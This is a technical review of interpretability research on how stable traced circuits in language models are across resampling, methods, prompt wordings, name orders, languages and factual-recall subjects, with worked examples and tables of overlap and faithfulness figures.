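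Oddly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap overlap to noisy edge scores, which make an average sensitive to which prompts it includes. That noise should affect fresh datasets too, so the tests may have differed in other ways. For instance, the name-completion circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% in the test with fresh datasets. The choice of ceiling can therefore decide the conclusion. For this model, an overlap of 0.6 between two phrasings would be well above the bootstrap ceiling of 0.39 but well below the fresh-dataset ceiling of 0.86.

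Many of these circuits are also tiny. The instruction-tuned Llama's name-completion circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 6/8, or 0.75. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on verb agreement because its circuit had only one edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations they report, only this one-edge circuit passes.

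Changing the settings had a much larger effect than changing the data. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG summed each edge's scores over the prompts, patched in average activations, and found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version took the median score, patched in activations from corrupted prompts, and found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

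On name completion, the circuits found by EAP-IG and by a variant that averages the gradient at only the two end points shared a single edge, for an overlap of 0.071. This low overlap is weaker evidence about mechanisms because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits found in GPT-2 small also depended on how much noise they added.

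### Reducing the noise with conductance

Part of the noise comes from how EAP-IG scores an edge. Averaging the gradient gives every point on the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt the same weight, although the activation may change a lot in one stretch and hardly at all in another. CEAP, the method from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weights each gradient by the change that happens there, a quantity called conductance. With K steps along the path, the two scores for an activation a are

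EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

The sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. Here a_k is the activation after k steps, and g_k is the gradient of the task metric with respect to the activation at that point. An edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers it carries.

Suppose the path has two steps. The activation rises by 9 in the first, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 3. If the gradient is constant within each step, the activation raises the metric by 9 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 12, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average gradient of 2 and gets 20.

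Errors like this can change which edges enter the circuit. For example, if a second activation rises by 5 in each step with a constant gradient of 1.5, both methods correctly score it 15. EAP-IG scores the first activation 20 and so ranks it above the second, although it matters less. CEAP scores the first activation 12 and correctly ranks it below the second.

The paper proves that conductance always gets this ranking right when the output is a sum of separate branches, while EAP-IG's integrated gradients can get it wrong. Real models only partly meet that condition, because components add their outputs to the residual stream but later components combine those outputs in more complicated ways.

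To test whether better scores make circuits more stable, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. They did this for verb agreement, name completion and the year task in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, treating each template separately because different templates tend to activate different circuits. CEAP's overlap between samples was higher than EAP-IG's in some cases and about the same in others. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so the higher overlap did not come from repeatedly choosing irrelevant edges.

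The runs used 200 steps along the path for both methods, far more than EAP-IG's default of 5. Better scoring also doesn't remove real differences between prompts, which Méloux and colleagues found even with exact patching.

Another experiment in the CEAP paper illustrates why a floor from unrelated tasks is necessary. It used models for Python code that other researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark in many different pieces of code. The fewer nonzero weights a model had, the more its circuits for these pieces of code overlapped. Circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, by a comparable amount, so the increase within the quotation mark task doesn't show that sparse models use one mechanism for it. They may simply use the same parts for more purposes.

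### Rewording a prompt against a measured ceiling

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests paraphrases against both a floor and a ceiling. The study traced circuits in language models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. For the ceiling, the researchers split a task's prompts into two random halves, traced a circuit on each half and compared the top edges. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

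With 100 edges per circuit, the split-half overlap ranged from 22.4% to 77.5%, depending on the model and the task. Random sets of edges, drawn only from those that occurred in the traces, overlapped by 0.5% to 6.8%. The split-half ceiling also depended on the amount of data. For Gemma-3-12B grading restaurant and business reviews, it was 46.5% with 500 pairs of prompts and 22.4% with 145. An overlap of 40% would therefore be close to the ceiling with 500 pairs, but with 145 it would be far above the ceiling and impossible to judge.

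The researchers then reworded only the instruction in the prompts, for example by replacing a question about how grammatical a sentence is with a request to rate its grammaticality. Next, they also renamed the labels in front of the text, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B". The table shows the edge overlap with the original circuit for circuits of 200 edges each.

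| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 73.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 66.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 74.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | 53.5% | 44.4% |

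The highest value was 74.9%, with a split-half ceiling of 65–70% and a random floor below 5%. According to the study, rewording an instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data.

The overlap between original and reworded prompts can exceed its ceiling, probably because the comparison favors the paraphrases. The two halves used to set the ceiling contain different texts to grade, and each has fewer prompts than the full set, so sampling noise lowers the ceiling. The reworded prompts contain the same texts as the originals, so much of that noise is the same in both circuits. A small effect of the wording could therefore go unnoticed. A stricter test would split the data the same way for both comparisons, taking the original prompts from one half and the reworded prompts from the other.

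Renaming the labels lowered the overlap in the table by a further 5 to 24 percentage points, to 42–56%. This is close to the 24–49% overlap between circuits for different grading tasks. With only 50 edges per circuit, Qwen2.5-7B's overlap on sentence similarity fell to 17.7%, which is still well above chance but no higher than for two different grading tasks. Components changed less than edges did, so some of the drop may come from the same heads and blocks exchanging information along different routes.

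### How much circuits for unrelated tasks overlap

Li and Subramani measured the baseline overlap between unrelated tasks most thoroughly. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and easy and challenging sets of science questions. They traced 1,000 prompts per task in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt's circuit C_i kept the top 10% of units, which were either components or individual MLP neurons.

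They first asked whether prompts for the same task have similar circuits. The task circuit S_P contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of the n prompt circuits. Reuse is the average fraction of a prompt circuit that belongs to it:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

For example, take three prompts with the circuits {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {A, B}, because C appears only once. The fractions are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the reuse is 0.83.

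At P = 50%, this measure gave a median of 88.6% for components and only 3.9% for neurons with EAP-IG. With relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradients by different rules, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%. Under a stricter definition, which required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit, mean component reuse with EAP-IG fell to 38.5%.

The overlap expected by chance differs between neurons and MLP blocks. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be zero. The 3.9% reuse is therefore small but above chance. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, choosing 24 of the 26 MLP blocks at random for each prompt would put every block in about 92% of the circuits, so reuse would be 100% even without a shared mechanism.

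High reuse within a task also means little if other tasks use the same components. With EAP-IG, component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, and two graphs from different methods could look unrelated even if they came from the same prompt. In the study of judge circuits, the circuits from two methods overlapped more, sharing 42% of edges on average, but those methods differed only in how they computed gradients.

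To test whether the circuits were specific to their tasks, Li and Subramani ablated them by setting their outputs to zero. The specificity gap is the difference between how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit and how much it lost, on average, when they removed another task's circuit. A gap of zero means a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits of other tasks.

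| Units and method | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 |

Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results. The components still matter despite the small gap for components. Removing an EAP-IG component circuit usually did much more damage than removing a random set with the same mix of heads and blocks, though the damage was not limited to one task.

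Li and Subramani also divided pairs of component circuits into a shared core and the parts that only one task used. Removing the core did the most damage for every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task mostly hurt other tasks as much as that task. But when they removed the components exclusive to addition, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost only 25%.

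In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three attention heads directed 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which suggests that it was mostly idle. Another attended to whatever mattered for the task, such as digits in addition problems and names in name-completion sentences. Overlap in these components is therefore little evidence that the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

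Measured overlap between prompts thus falls as the units get finer. An MLP block does so many jobs that it matters for almost any prompt. A neuron responds to narrower details, many of which change from one prompt to the next even when the task stays the same. Similarly, Franco and colleagues report that prompts in different languages share components but often not the signals between those components. Before knowing anything about two prompts, we should therefore expect high overlap in their components and low overlap in their neurons.

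### Features do not yet solve the problem

Li and Subramani's preliminary test in Gemma-2-2B used features as the unit instead of components or neurons. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct an activation instead of imitating an MLP block. The test used 16,384 features for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers.

| Unit | Reuse at P = 50% | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
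|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features behaved much like neurons. Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were also smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. A dictionary with four times as many features per layer left reuse unchanged on two of three tasks and slightly lowered it on addition.

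The test covers one model and counts only exact matches. It doesn't show how consistent features would be if they were grouped by function, as researchers do with attribution graphs. The name-completion results suggest that grouping could matter. The model's accuracy stayed at 100% when Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that at least half of the prompts shared, but the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000 when they removed each prompt's own top features.

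They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. An exact comparison would therefore find similarity only in the part of the graph that the answer doesn't depend on, even if the model selects every name in the same way.

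## Indirect object identification across name orders, wordings and languages

In indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, a model must complete a sentence with one of two names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, the indirect object of "gave". John is the subject and already occurs twice. The task suits comparisons between prompts because researchers can reorder the names, reword the sentence or translate it without changing the right answer.

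### The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small

Most of this work starts from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. On the example above, its main types of head do the following:

- **Previous token heads** copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
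- **Induction heads** also act at the second "John", but attend to the word after the first one. Their output likewise signals that John is repeated.
- **S-inhibition heads** act at the last word, where the model produces its answer. They attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to John.
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

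Together, the heads seem to follow a simple algorithm that finds the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the other. These steps don't depend on wording or name order, so we might expect GPT-2 small to use the same mechanism on every version of the task.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On ordinary prompts, the full model's logit for the right name was on average 3.48 higher than for the wrong one. With only the circuit intact, the difference was 3.12. They define faithfulness as the second number divided by the first, which gives 0.895, and they don't subtract the score of a fully ablated model.

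### Sentences in which both names repeat

They then wrote prompts on which the algorithm should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" into the example above, just before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so removing repeated names leaves no answer. Another version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should output "John".

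GPT-2 small still tends to get these prompts right. When both names occur twice, its logit difference is 2.12, which means it prefers Mary by about 89% to 11%. The table compares the model with the 2022 circuit and with new circuits the researchers found for these prompts.

| | Ordinary prompts | Both names twice | Mary three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
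| Logit difference, 2022 circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Faithfulness, 2022 circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |
| Logit difference, new circuit | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Faithfulness, new circuit | – | 0.77 | 0.79 |

On the new prompts, the 2022 circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, but this is an artifact of ablation. To test the circuit, the researchers overwrite every path outside it with its average activation. The circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such paths from other words, because those had little effect on ordinary prompts. On the new prompts, the second "Mary" matters too, but the ablation overwrites its paths. Keeping only John's paths means the circuit can detect only that John is repeated, so it suppresses John and outputs Mary, the correct answer.

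Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject. They traced it through individual heads, where 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The imbalance starts in duplicate token head 3.0 and passes through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may explain why that model still usually prefers "Mary".

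A researcher who checked only whether the circuit answers "Mary" would have wrongly concluded that it generalizes almost perfectly. The attention patterns would have supported the same mistake, since most heads in the isolated circuit attended to their usual words almost exactly as much as on ordinary prompts.

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, the researchers restored some of the missing paths. When both names occur twice, adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads and previous token heads best matched the full model. When "Mary" occurs three times, another 10 edges were needed from the third mention. Both new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the 2022 circuit. The 2022 circuit's 110 edges make up 92% of the edges in the first new circuit and 85% in the second.

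These percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because researchers who start from an old circuit and only add edges will always find a large overlap. But Nainani and colleagues also searched the whole model with path patching, which changes what a head sends along one path while leaving its other effects alone. The original name movers still had the largest direct effects on the answer, and the original S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers. The claim that the model reuses these heads is therefore based on interventions. Reuse may not fully explain the model's behavior, though, since the new circuits account for less than 80% of its logit difference.

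The experiment also shows that node overlap can miss differences between circuits. The 2022 circuit shares every node with the new circuits, yet it overstates the model's preference for Mary by a factor of 2.6 when Mary occurs three times. This is because it lacks 20 edges that lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress Mary. Edge overlap could also miss this difference if the graph ignored token positions, because the new edges from "Mary" would merge with the existing edges from "John" to the same heads.

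The three-step algorithm also needs revising. The model detects that both names repeat, so something else must determine which one it suppresses. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the previous token head 2.2 is largely responsible, because it favors whichever name comes first. Both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary comes first. The evidence for head 2.2's role comes largely from its attention patterns, and the researchers leave a detailed study to future work.

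### Different features for the two name orders

Name order also matters on ordinary prompts. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary". They decomposed GPT-2 small's activations into features and traced contributions backward from the answer, dropping each feature as soon as its contribution fell below a threshold.

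The two graphs involved the same attention heads, which largely matched the 2022 circuit, but the features were completely different. When John comes first, the computation goes roughly like this:

1. A feature marks "Mary" as the name that follows "and".
2. At the second "John", other features carry the information that "and" came after the first "John".
3. At the final "to", this information activates features for retrieving the name after "and".
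4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Retrieving the name after "and" can't work when Mary comes first, because that name is then John. Instead, a feature marks "Mary" as a central entity, a person or object likely to be the main topic. The features at "to" then retrieve that entity.

So the heads are the same, but the model identifies Mary by different properties. The evidence is limited to one pair of prompts, and Ge and colleagues call their illustration of the difference non-rigorous. They calculated contributions without ablating anything, which prevents backup heads from distorting the result, but they therefore did not test whether changing the features changes the answer. One test would be to mention another prominent person before Mary. If the model retrieves a central entity, that person should compete with Mary, a possibility that Ge and colleagues mention.

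Franco and colleagues compared the two orders on a much larger scale, using ACC++ to trace the signals that direct each head's attention. They created 100 prompts for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, or 3,000 in total. They traced every prompt the model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within them.

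How clearly the clusters separate depends on the unit of comparison. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, 10,296 possible edges in this kind of graph, and 658,944 possible pairs of an edge and a signal direction. Different kinds of prompt tended to separate more clearly when compared by edges than by nodes, and more clearly still when compared by signals. Comparing nodes is therefore more likely to suggest a single mechanism.

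Franco and colleagues then took a representative circuit from each cluster and compared the combined signals that each head received. Head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in both circuits. The signals to name mover 9.9 changed with the name order, and their cosine similarity was negative at the last word and near zero at the name the head attends to. Head 3.2 received signals when the wrong name came first that were similar to those head 4.7 received when the right name came first. Matching heads by number would treat these two as unrelated.

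Franco and colleagues' descriptions of the signals partly agree with those of Ge and colleagues. When the wrong name comes first, Franco and colleagues found a "second item" signal, which is close to "the name after 'and'". This agreement is good evidence because ACC++ doesn't use learned features. The accounts match less well when the right name comes first, since a central entity is different from a loose cue about parallel structure. Both studies used language models to help describe their findings, so the exact wording of these labels shouldn't be given much weight.

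The two orders also share part of the mechanism. In both representative circuits, the same five MLP blocks mark the right name as a proper noun, and this mark helps head 9.9 attend to it. When the wrong name comes first, the mark also feeds into the heads that write the "second item" signal.

The two clusters are compatible with the complete node overlap that Nainani and colleagues found, because those circuits cover prompts in both name orders and a head counts as shared regardless of which signals it receives.

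The division into clusters is based only on overlap. The experiments that removed or strengthened signals did not compare the two name orders. A direct test would replace the signals that reach head 9.9 in one order with those from the other and check whether the head still attends to the right name.

### Different groupings in other models

Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, but its circuits grouped differently. They formed many small clusters that followed the wording of the prompt, with little division by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording divided the circuits cleanly. Circuits for the two orders tended to separate, but several clusters mixed both orders and wordings. The model may be responding to finer details of the prompt than these two properties. Because the groupings differ between models, finding that prompts share a circuit in one model is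 poor evidence that they share one in another.

Circuits in separate clusters can also implement the same algorithm. Franco and colleagues compared two wordings in Pythia-160M, one with the phrase "were working at the store" and one with "were commuting to the station". The signals in the two representative circuits matched almost one to one. Most of the strong matches involved the same head in both circuits, with only the names or objects exchanged.

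One difference arose because the sentence about commuting, "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a stack to", contains "to" twice. In its circuit, head 4.5 acts on the second "to" as well as on the repeated name, and its output marks that "to" as the word that introduces the recipient. The sentence about working has only one "to", so its circuit doesn't need this step. A small addition to an otherwise shared mechanism, similar to the extra edges for a repeated "Mary", can therefore put two prompts in different clusters.

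The match was weaker in Gemma-2 2B, even between two similar wordings. One began "The [place] [name] and [name] went to had a [object]", and the other began "Friends [name] and [name] found a [object] at the [place]". Both continued with one person giving the object to the other. Among the heads that appeared in both circuits, some, such as 5.0, received almost identical signals, while others, including 1.4 and 8.1, received nearly unrelated ones.

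### Four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. They wrote four sentences in each language, including English, using both name orders and names natural in that language. This gave 800 prompts, which they traced in the multilingual model mGPT and in Gemma-2 2B.

The circuits for all four languages shared most of their heads and MLP blocks. When the comparison included signals, the circuits in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, although Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. So mGPT seems to use some signals in every language and others only in particular ones. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

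The researchers then tested whether circuits differ more between languages that are less closely related. For each pair of languages, they averaged the Jaccard distance between matching prompts and compared it with distances from URIEL+, a database of language properties. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for distance in the language family tree. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. The other four kinds of distance, which included geography and sound systems, showed no significant correlation.

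These correlations come from only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The pairs are not independent, because each language appears in three of them. Spanish, French and Portuguese are Romance languages and English is not, so a contrast between English and the other three could by itself produce much of the correlation. The names also varied by language, which may account for some of the differences in signals. All of this evidence is about overlap, and only an intervention could show that a signal from a Spanish prompt can have the same function in a French one.

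### Whether a task has one complete circuit

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports more generally that circuits depend on the template in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, for name completion, the year task and verb agreement. The most striking case is verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuits for the two groups of templates have near-zero overlap. The paper argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in an unlimited number of ways. If so, an intervention that works on known templates could fail on a new one.

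The warning about new templates is reasonable, but near-zero overlap doesn't show that a complete circuit is impossible to find. An unlimited number of templates could still fall into a few groups with similar circuits, as the verb-agreement templates did. Overlap can also be low because several different circuits are faithful to the same behavior.

Some of the difference may also come from the sentences themselves. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with "senators", so the model must carry information from near the start of the sentence to the end. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb agrees with the last word, so the model doesn't have to carry that information forward. The two prompts therefore require different steps, although both test verb agreement. The paper instead interprets different circuits as a sign of redundant algorithms,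 since a person could use one algorithm for all the prompts.

The paper's one test by intervention also uses these two prompts. The researchers traced a circuit for each prompt, then ran each prompt with the other's circuit. The scores are the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
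| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.126. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 0.01. The overlap is the same whichever circuit comes first, so a single similarity score like this could not have predicted that exchanging the circuits would give very different results in the two directions. The sentence about senators kept most of its score with the other sentence's circuit, while the sentence about teachers switched to the wrong verb form.

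The paper describes the switch as the borrowed circuit pushing the answer in the wrong direction, but the switch shows only that the circuit failed to transfer. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. The model would therefore favor the plural even if the circuit transmitted nothing useful.

The paper suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, instead of letting people decide which prompts belong together. That would make the idea of a complete circuit meaningful again. But the paper acknowledges that there is no principled way yet to determine which templates use the same circuit.

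Another possible remedy is to train models with few nonzero weights, which might force them to handle all templates with one compact circuit. The paper tested this on the models for Python code, using the quotation mark task and a second task of predicting what follows "else" or "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits for different templates of the same task. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

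| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is the fairest comparison, because its test loss is closest to that of the dense model. Its circuits overlapped less across templates than the dense model's on the quotation task, and about as much on the other task. All ten sparse models had lower overlap on the quotation task than either of the two dense models. Among the sparse models, overlap across templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between different tasks, so there is no clear sign that sparse training merges the circuits for different templates. This result, too, is based only on overlap.

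### Edges that recur across prompts

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found more sharing between prompts. They wanted to explain a model's answer to one specific prompt, but tracing only that prompt often worked badly. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits traced from single name-completion prompts recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on those prompts. A task circuit of the same size recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the gap to noisy gradients and to scoring each edge separately, which ignores how edges work together.

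*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a similar problem with ordinary name-completion prompts. It traced a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, allowing up to 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total. Even then, faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by more than 0.2 on average. Part of that gap may come from prompts where the denominator of the faithfulness score is tiny, but the gap is still a reason not to treat one prompt's graph as a complete account of how the model answers it.

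Wu and Barez score circuits with a modified measure of faithfulness that treats doing too well as an error. In the notation for ordinary faithfulness, it is

NDF = 1 − min(|m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|, 1)

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is 1 when the circuit matches the full model and falls toward 0 as the circuit deviates in either direction. It would have penalized the artifact that Nainani and colleagues found. If the fully ablated model has a logit difference of zero, the 2022 circuit scores 0.71 on prompts where both names occur twice and 0 on prompts where Mary occurs three times.

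They look for better circuits by testing ones traced on other prompts. For each name-completion prompt, they also trace nine others from the same dataset, then run the original prompt with each of the ten circuits and keep the one with the highest NDF. In one example, the prompt's own circuit failed, but small circuits from other prompts reproduced the model's behavior on it. This is evidence from intervention that a circuit can carry over between prompts. It also means a poor circuit for one prompt may reflect noisy tracing, even if the model uses a mechanism it shares with other prompts.

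However, the best of ten circuits on a single prompt could also score well by chance, so Wu and Barez picked a prompt at random and compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from that prompt, five from other prompts, and a task circuit based on 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, or 13% of each circuit. Tracing only the chosen prompt would have missed another 23 edges that appeared in all six other circuits. In further comparisons, the average Jaccard overlap was around 0.3, and five more randomly chosen prompts also showed substantial sharing.

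For this task, the other prompts, which Wu and Barez call paraphrases, are existing prompts with some words swapped. The 66 edges therefore show that part of the circuit is stable when words such as names change. They are weaker evidence about real rewording, which separated the clusters in Pythia-160M.

Seven random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge, so chance alone can't explain the 66 edges these circuits share. But EAP-IG, the method Wu and Barez used, tends to select the same small part of the model repeatedly. Some of the 66 edges might also appear in circuits for an unrelated task, and tracing such a task would show how many. Overlap is also the only evidence for the shared core. Ablating only those edges, and separately running the model with only those edges intact, would help show whether they select the right name or do something more general that many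 prompts need.

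## Factual recall across subjects and phrasings

In factual recall, the model has to supply an answer it learned in training, whereas in the name-completion task the answer is already in the prompt. Researchers can vary a factual prompt by changing the subject, for example from Dallas to Oakland, which usually changes the answer, or by rewording the prompt while keeping the answer the same. There is much more evidence about changing the subject than about rewording.

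### The usual account of recall

The usual account comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and colleagues, 2023). On a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", recall has two main stages. First, MLP blocks in the early layers add facts the model has learned about the subject to the representation at the subject's last token, "Tower". Later, attention heads at the last token of the prompt extract the fact needed to complete the prompt.

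If this is right, the circuits for prompts about different subjects could share nearly all their components. The MLP blocks would add different facts for the Colosseum than for another subject, but the same heads could extract the city.

Both papers studied GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embedding, which made the right answer less likely, then restored one activation at a time from the clean run. The indirect effect of an activation is

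IE = P(answer with the activation restored) − P(answer with the noisy subject)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring an early MLP output raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.05 to 0.30. The indirect effect is 0.25.

Early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had large effects in the GPT and LLaMA models, as the usual account predicts, but in the Qwen and DeepSeek models early attention outputs had large effects instead. A second test didn't fit this result, because holding those attention outputs at their noisy values barely reduced the effect of restoring other activations. Choe and colleagues concluded that the second test doesn't suppress attention strongly enough. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still fitted the subject, which again pointed to early attention.

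The correction is narrower than it appears, partly because the DeepSeek model in the main comparison derives from Qwen, so the two are not independent examples. Early attention also brings information about the earlier words of a name to its last token. Without "Eiffel", "Tower" could refer to any tower, so removing early attention could damage recall even if MLP blocks still look up the facts.

### Changing the city

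In the Dallas and Oakland graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, recall involves an intermediate step because neither prompt names the state. Some groups of features have the same role and content in both graphs, while others have the same role but different content.

| Role | Dallas prompt | Oakland prompt |
|---|---|---|
| City in the prompt | Dallas | Oakland |
| Intermediate state | Texas | California |
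| Requested fact | capital | capital |
| Kind of answer | say a capital | say a capital |
| Specific answer | say Austin | say Sacramento |

The researchers tested the Dallas graph by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give completions that weren't capitals. So the model processes the place and the requested fact partly separately, then combines them. The researchers had labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes it less likely that they fitted the labels to the results.

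The swap from Texas to California changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the later steps can work with different inputs. In similar swaps with places that are not US states, however, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

The Dallas and Oakland prompts share a route with different contents, whereas a memorized link straight from Dallas to Austin would be a different route to the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has this kind of shortcut, so the swap shows only that the two-step route is strong enough to change the answer when researchers intervene on it.

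The Dallas prompt was also chosen from the cases where attribution graphs worked well. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested many more swaps, using Gemma-2-2B. Their method forms supernodes automatically from the way features respond to other prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where each feature is most active on these probes, and fixed rules then assign it one of four roles:

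- A dictionary feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes.
- A concept feature peaks on several related words.
- A relationship feature is active more evenly across the prompt.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", and takes its name from a nearby content word. It must be in layer 7 or later.

Features with the same role and name form a group. The probes help because a single prompt can be misleading. For example, one feature is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it might respond only to that word. On the probes, it also peaks on "the" and "as", and it is most active on a "the" just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital".

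The paper also counts which features recur when the city changes from Dallas to Oakland:

| Features | Number | Share of influence, Dallas | Share of influence, Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both graphs, same group | 119 | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| In both graphs, different group | 29 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| In one graph only | 55 for Dallas, 62 for Oakland | 21.7% | 19.5% |

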